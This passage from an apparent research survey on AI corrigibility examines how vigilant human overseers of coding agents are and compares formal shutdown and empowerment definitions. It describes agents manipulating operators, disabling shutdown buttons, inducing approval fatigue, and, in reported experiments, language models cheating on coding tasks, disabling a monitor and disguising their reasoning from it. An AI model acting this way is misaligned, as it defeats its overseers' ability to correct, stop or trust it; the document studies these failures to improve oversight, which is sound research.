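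No setting of β can reproduce this behaviour, as with other systematic mistakes. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model can, because it includes a probability ν that a person acts out of habit. If testers approve everything out of habit but refuse every dangerous command when they think about it, ν is about 0.83 early in a session and 0.95 after 50 requests. A designer who measured ν at the start and treated it as fixed would expect people to catch more than three times as many dangerous commands as they catch later. An agent can also raise ν by asking for permission more often.

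The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. Human review added little to it. People stopped six (5%) of the 116 commands that the check let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 90.5% if human and automated misses had been independent.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors that were harder to see. They asked 36 people to complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). When they missed it, 79% of their confidence ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

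The overseers' success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so no single rate describes them. Participants who rated themselves advanced programmers succeeded 57% of the time and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown participants their earlier results.

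In two other tasks, the tests failed and a comment pointed out the error. Participants readily recognised these faults, but the warning affected their later work only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 if they had completed a task with correct code in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an overseer's vigilance can depend on what the agent did a few minutes earlier. A human model that always predicts the same response would not capture this.

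The study is also relevant to Heitzig and Potham's suggestion to estimate β from observations, possibly including brain recordings. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked participants' eye movements, heart rate and breathing, but none of these reliably distinguished the errors people caught from those they missed. Time was more informative. People took an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the error and 5.8 when they didn't. Those who caught it also spent a larger share of the time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A robot that treated constant activity as a sign of attention could therefore prefer the less vigilant operator.

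### Records of everyday use

Experiments with planted errors show which errors people miss in an artificial setting. Usage records cover real work, but they rarely show which actions a vigilant overseer would have stopped.

Anthropic says that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. We can't infer much about users' vigilance from that rate alone. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who refuses every dangerous command, and 2.9% of the others as a matter of taste, would approve about 97% of requests. So would a user who never notices danger and refuses 3% for other reasons.

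Other records suggest that many users no longer want to review each action. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and most of these rules allowed almost any code to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as a response to approval fatigue, when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind prediction that attackers will deliberately induce such fatigue or show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. An agent trying to avoid shutdown could use the same tactics.

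Experience seems to change how people supervise agents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a February 2026 Anthropic study of Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users may be watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. But users who have switched off approval requests can no longer object by refusing permission, so they have to interrupt instead. Interruptions could therefore have risen without any change in how much users notice.

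The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of experience from differences in who keeps using the product. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, adds that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may just be people learning to adjust the settings. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That could mean that the agent made fewer mistakes, that staff paid less attention, or both.

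An independent dataset gives a similar interruption rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, with little change over time. They pushed back on about 46%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported.

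Users approve 97% of permission requests but object to nearly half of an agent's replies. A permission request concerns one command, often a technical one, while a reply shows the result. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. People seem to examine plans and results much more closely than the commands in between. Objecting to a result is often good enough in programming, because the developer can undo the change, but it doesn't help if a command has already deleted the only copy of a file.

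Frequent objections don't guarantee that people catch serious problems. In 41% of Baumann and colleagues' sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. Developers objected about as often in these sessions as in others, but the code introduced 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code that people wrote themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, and an automated scanner counted the weaknesses, but the result fits Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that people can be busy supervising an agent and still miss hidden errors.

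*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make the consequences clear; some reports fall into both groups. These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many dangerous actions users stopped.

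Real overseers also expose an ambiguity in the definition of vigilance, which depends on the information the human has. A user who approves a routine-looking request to run a file called setup.py may be vigilant even if the file contains something destructive. A dangerous command that appears in full on the screen is a harder case. If information means whatever is on the screen, most of Anthropic's testers were not vigilant. If it means only what a person has read and understood, someone who never looks at the screen could count as vigilant. Designers have to choose between these definitions before they can measure vigilance. The first is stricter, and it is safer because it doesn't reward an agent for overwhelming its overseer.

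### Why average accuracy says little about vigilance

Suppose designers build a simulated overseer that matches real users on every ordinary command. One command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the simulated overseer refuses 98% of those, while real users refuse 13.6%. The simulated overall approval rate is then only 0.08 percentage points too low. If real users approve 97% of commands, it would take about 160,000 recorded decisions for that gap to equal two standard errors. Planting ten dangerous commands would usually expose the problem, because the designers would expect nearly all of them to be refused and real users would refuse only one or two.

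The designers think that people miss 2% of dangerous commands, but the real figure is 86%. The limit on the average loss from missed shutdowns is therefore 43 times as high as they believe, a much larger difference than the gap in approval rates.

The experiments give mixed results on whether simulations are too optimistic. People coped with a bad partner better than Carroll and colleagues' simulation predicted, whereas most of Zhou and colleagues' simulated users made the agent look better than it was. Tests with planted errors suggest that a simulated overseer who reads every message would also be too optimistic, at least after a long session. One likely reason for the difference is feedback. Overcooked players could see themselves colliding with the agent and adjust, and the programmers recognised errors when a test failed. People who approved a dangerous command or accepted faulty code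 saw nothing go wrong, so they had no reason to change. If this is right, models of human overseers will tend to be most overoptimistic when an agent's mistakes are hidden, which is also when a missed shutdown can do the most damage.

Planted errors can correct a human model only for the kind of supervision tested. Anthropic's testers saw individual commands. Users reject 39% of plans, but that rate doesn't establish whether they are better at spotting danger in a plan, because people reject plans for many harmless reasons, such as preferring a different design. To find out whether showing plans makes overseers more vigilant, researchers would have to put the same danger in a plan for some testers and in a command for others.

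## Definitions that need less prediction of the human

Some researchers have looked for definitions and training methods that don't need an accurate forecast of the overseer's behavior, instead of trying to improve the human model.

### What the human could do

Turner's policy-modification corrigibility depends on what a person could do to the agent, however unlikely they are to do it. Formally, it is

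max I(human's policy now; agent's policy at a later time n).

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the policies the person can think of. If they could reliably install any one of eight new policies in the agent, the measure is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, even if they never do so. The formula contains no β and no probability of a shutdown request.

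In Turner's example, a person and an agent are choosing whether a room should be red or blue. The person can use a terminal to give the agent a new policy, but the agent moves first. Suppose the person has one chance to install any of eight policies. If the correction fails, the agent keeps its old policy, which isn't one of the eight.

| What the agent does | Measured corrigibility |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 bits |
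| Argues for red | 3 bits |
| Manipulates the person, so that half of all corrections fail | 1.5 bits |
| Disables the terminal | 0 bits |
| Always paints the room itself, ignoring corrections | 0 bits |

Arguing doesn't lower the agent's score, because the person has policies that ignore the argument. Manipulation does lower it, because it overrides the person whatever they try to do. But in this example, the rules of the game specify which actions override people. For a real person, someone would have to find out which messages that person can resist.

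Turner warned that the measure is hard to estimate and that a capable AI system could not safely optimise it. An agent that always does the opposite of what people ask can get the maximum score, because its policy still depends on theirs. An agent that kills the person just before making the change they asked for can also get the maximum score.

The set of policies that a person can think of is also a human model, because someone has to decide which policies to include, even though each one gets a yes or no instead of a probability. *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* gives the example of a person locked in a box with a computer that gives complete control over the agent to anyone who types the password. The agent is highly corrigible if typing the password counts as something the person could do, but not corrigible at all if that is ruled out because they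 don't know the password. A random guess at a password of eight lower-case letters has about a 1 in 209 billion chance of being right.

Taking the maximum creates another problem, because the agent can choose which of the person's options to respond to. tailcalled points out that the agent could offer to obey people only after they enter a torture chamber. Nobody would enter, so the agent would score well and never have to change. It could also let people rewrite its behaviour only in situations that will never arise. Turner replied that he had meant to describe one aspect of corrigibility, not to propose a solution.

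### Empowerment

Turner based his measure on empowerment, an older measure of how much someone's actions can affect the world. A person's empowerment in state s is

max I(their next T actions; the state after T steps | s).

Engineers call this quantity a channel capacity. If nothing happens by chance, it is the logarithm of the number of states the person could reach in T steps.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment without working out what the person wanted. One of their examples is a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. The robot opens B and C, because opening the others wouldn't let the person reach anywhere new. The robot doesn't need to predict where the person will go, but it does need to know that they can't fit through A.

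In one experiment, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. The researchers compared an assistant that increased the person's empowerment with others that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Considers two goals, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
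| Considers two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Considers every cell | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure, but the person took nearly twice as long as with an assistant whose short list of possible goals included the right one.

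Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander with an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Channel capacity took too long to calculate during play, so the copilot received a bonus for states from which ten random simulated flights ended far apart. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. With the bonus, the copilot learned to slow and steady the craft, which made the craft easier to steer.

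If the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go anywhere and landing would leave it no options. An agent that maximised its overseer's options could similarly resist shutdown, because a running agent can still take other orders.

The experiment also relied on a simulated human pilot, which repeated its previous action 85% of the time, to train the copilots before they learned from each participant. Because the pilot and copilot flew the same craft, the bonus couldn't measure the person's control separately from the copilot's.

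### From what people could do to what they do

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Vivek Myers and colleagues, 2024) defines effective empowerment as the mutual information between a person's current action and later states, calculated using the person's actual behaviour. An assistant can estimate it from recorded interactions, so nobody has to list what the person could do.

This makes the measure easier to estimate but worse as a measure of oversight. Suppose an overseer has working "continue" and "stop" buttons, so the channel capacity is 1 bit. Effective empowerment is only 0.08 bits if the overseer presses "stop" 1% of the time in a given situation, but 1 bit if they decide by tossing a coin. An agent that maximised effective empowerment would therefore prefer the overseer who tosses a coin, whereas Heitzig and Potham's measure assigns less power to people who choose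 at random.

Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward a person achieves. But the proof assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, goals spread evenly over all states, and a world in which every state is reachable. It also averages over goals, so it doesn't protect anyone's particular goal. Their example is a family who want a child. Having one reduces the family's options for holidays, but an assistant shouldn't try to prevent it.

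They tested the method in Overcooked with a simulated player that imitated recorded people. In a cramped kitchen, the assistant and the simulated player scored an average of 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' method. They did not test it with real people, who might behave differently from the simulated player.

### Assistants that stop at a decision

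Researchers can also use language models to estimate how much a person's next action matters. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) reason that a programmer has little influence over the future while typing something predictable, so their coding assistant learns to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

To find these points, a language model estimates the probability of each token in a finished program. Each training example continues as long as the combined probability of its tokens stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.5. The first two have a combined probability of 0.87 and all three have 0.44, so the assistant learns to write two tokens and leave the third to the programmer.

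Eighteen programmers compared this assistant with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more, although with so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 52% to 94%. The programmers accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's. But the trained assistant made fewer suggestions, so they accepted about 17 per person from it, compared with 21 from the untrained model. They seem to have valued fewer interruptions more than extra text.

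The method doesn't infer the programmer's goal, but the language model that estimates the probabilities is still a model of the human. If it gives a line of code a 90% chance when a particular programmer would write it only half the time, the assistant will make a decision the programmer should have made. Another language model, rather than human programmers, wrote the programs used for training. The threshold in the study with people was only about 6%, so the assistant could write text that the person was far from certain to write.

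Training on people's approval would not avoid the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used an AI model to write 3,600 conversations in which a reply could take a decision away from the user, for example by telling them what to value. A preference model, which predicts which replies people will like, sometimes ranked such replies above ones that left the decision to the user. The paper recommends making empowerment an explicit part of the training signal.

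### Indifference to the request

Another way to reduce the dependence on prediction is to remove the agent's reason to influence whether it is asked to shut down. Utility indifference does this by compensating the agent for a shutdown request, so that it expects the same reward with or without one. The agent then has no reason to lie, so it doesn't need to predict how a lie would affect anyone. In the three-step shutdown problem, a shutdown reward of exactly 10 made the agent indifferent in this way.

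Some prediction remains, because the compensation depends on how well the task goes when nobody requests shutdown. Suppose a task is worth 10 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if a fault occurs, which happens 10% of the time. If the operator stops the agent at every fault, every run without a shutdown is fault-free, so the agent expects 10 from those runs. If the operator never notices faults, the agent expects 9. So a vigilant operator makes a faulty plan look better to the agent. The agent also chooses its first action as if no request will come, so it may build other agents that can't be shut down.

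Causal indifference fixes both problems by setting the request by hand. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)],

where R_N is its reward for the task and R_S is its reward for shutting down. The first term imagines that the human has told the agent to continue, and the second that they have told it to stop. The agent prepares for both, and the probability of a request appears nowhere. In the example with faults, the first term is 9 whether or not the operator is paying attention.

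Carey and Everitt prove that each method gives a form of shutdown instructability, but only under strong conditions.

| Condition | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | The policies it favours must happen to keep the human vigilant | The same |
| Obedience | The agent must still be able to obey after any first action it favours | At least one obedient policy must exist |
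| Caution | Every policy must be cautious | The policies it favours must be cautious |
| Requests | Both requests must be possible under every policy | No condition |
| Result | Weak shutdown instructability | Full shutdown instructability |

The vigilance condition assumes what designers most need to establish. Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep people informed or stops it from manipulating them for reasons unrelated to the shutdown request. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulating the operator increases the agent's reward for its task, so under both methods the agent manipulates the operator and then obeys. Some operators fail to request a shutdown that they want, and average utility falls to −¼, which is worse than shutting down.

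The agent no longer has to predict the request, but designers still have to predict whether people will stay vigilant around it. Designers might be able to predict this for an agent that sorts files and has little contact with people. A chatbot influences people as part of its job, so removing one reason to influence them leaves many others.

### Making it costless to refuse

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* changes an agent's goal so that it accepts updates, including shutdown, through channels that the designers have designated. With each action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives, and refusing costs nothing. It then gives each option the score

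predicted long-run reward if it refuses updates + δ if it accepts them,

where δ is a small bonus. The agent picks the option with the highest score at each step, without considering its scores at later steps.

As before, the task is worth 10, shutdown is worth 0, and the overseer requests shutdown with probability 0.4. Disabling the shutdown button before starting the task takes time and lowers the task's value to 9. The last column uses δ = 1.

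| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task and accept shutdown | 6 | 11 |
| Disable the button and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button and accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

The agent now does the task and accepts shutdown. The transformation replaces the 6, the only value that depended on a prediction of the overseer, with 11. Because the agent gets the same credit as if it had refused to shut down, it has no reason to try to prevent a shutdown request.

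Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid designated updates. He also proves that an agent with this goal performs as well as one with the original goal until someone sends an update, provided that the same action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. Whether this condition holds depends on how people respond to the agent's goal. An overseer who learns that an agent is corrigible may cooperate with it more, which Hudson considers likely, but may also watch it less.

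Assuming that the agent loses nothing by refusing is also a prediction about the overseer. Suppose the overseer would cut the power half the time if the agent refused an order. Doing the task and refusing is then worth only 10 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 8. Disabling the button is still worth 9, because no order arrives and nobody cuts the power. With the bonus, the agent's best option is to disable the button and "accept" orders that can no longer reach it. It chooses this option whenever it predicts more than a 25% chance that refusal would lead to a power cut.

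A fully trained agent accepts every order, so people never see the refusal that this prediction is about. During training, the agent does refuse some updates, so it can learn what refusal leads to. With human overseers, designers would have to either let it refuse real orders or simulate the overseers' reactions.

The transformed agent accepted updates in experiments. In a gridworld, an official shutdown tile sent a request 90% of the time. The transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, while agents trained in four other ways did so in less than 10%. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Describing the transformed goal in the prompt reduced how often they disabled the monitor from 73% to 1%, and how often they tried to disguise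 their reasoning from about 17% to 0.1%.

The models still tried to cheat about 92% of the time. This did little harm because the monitor, another language model, caught almost every attempt. If the monitor had caught only 13.6% of attempts, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's human testers refused, about four out of five tasks would have ended in undetected cheating.

Hudson says that the transformation makes an agent obedient, but that any vigilance or caution must come from its original goal. The agent in the chemical plant could therefore accept every shutdown order and still send its operator a report every minute. If the original goal rewards only production, the agent has no reason to check whether anyone reads the reports. It could even mislead the operator if this increased production.

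### Planning for several possible humans

Designers who don't know which model of the human is right can require a plan to do well under every model in a set. The agent calculates each plan's value under each model and chooses the plan whose lowest value is highest.

Carey and Everitt use two models to show why planning for the worst case can help. A person wants one of three things and tells the agent which. In one model, manipulation changes the person's answer in a predictable way, so the agent can still infer what they want. In the other, manipulation doesn't affect the answer. An agent that maximises the person's expected utility will manipulate them whichever model it thinks more likely, for an expected utility of slightly more than ⅔. If it is wrong about the model, the person gets a utility of −⅔. Leaving the person alone and doing as they ask gives ⅔ under both models, so an agent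 that plans for the worst case does that.

The same rule changes the choice in the chemical plant. In one model, the operator reads everything, while in another he or she soon stops reading routine reports. The last column adds an operator who is asleep and never requests shutdown.

| Plan | Reads everything | Stops reading reports | Asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: alarm | 0.60 | 0.70 | −9.10 |
| B: reports | 0.85 | −1.10 | −9.10 |
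| Stop work | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent considers only the first two models and is 90% sure that the operator reads everything, the average value is 0.66 for plan B and 0.61 for plan A. An agent that maximises the average therefore picks B. An agent that plans for the worst case picks A, because A's lowest value is 0.60 and B's is −1.10. If the operator does read everything, choosing A yields 0.25 less per run than choosing B.

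With the sleeping operator included, each working plan has a worst-case value of −9.10, so the agent stops work. It would stop even if the designers put the chance of a sleeping operator at one in a million, because the rule ignores probabilities. Leaving that model out lets the plant run but removes the protection if the operator does fall asleep. Designers therefore still need to judge how people behave, but they can specify a range of behavior instead of a single prediction.

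A worst-case rule is most useful when some plan works no matter how people respond, as respect-and-obey does in the chatbot example. No such plan exists in the sleeping operator case, because any agent that keeps working needs someone or something to stop it when a fault occurs.

### Asking the overseer

An agent can also ask the overseer instead of predicting their answer. It describes its plan before acting and waits for approval. The overseer's real answer reflects any habits or biases that a model of them would have missed.

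Definitions that rely less on predicting the overseer take more of the overseer's time and attention. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. Ellis and colleagues designed their coding assistant to avoid asking questions because interruptions can break a programmer's concentration. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each answer takes 30 seconds, its overseer spends an hour and 40 minutes a day answering.

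Asking often can also make the overseer's answers worse. Suppose an overseer refuses 17% of dangerous actions during the first 50 requests of a day and 5% after that, roughly the pattern among Anthropic's testers. If one of the day's 200 actions is dangerous and is equally likely to come at any point, the overseer has an 8% chance of refusing it. An agent that asked about only ten actions would keep the refusal rate at 17%, but it might not ask about the dangerous one. Asking less often is safer only if the ten include the dangerous action more than about 47% of the time. To choose those ten, the agent has to predict which actions the overseer would want to stop.

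The timing of the question matters too, because a chatbot that has already manipulated its user will get a manipulated answer. It could ask at the start of the conversation, before it has influenced the user, but the user would then have to decide without knowing how the conversation will go.
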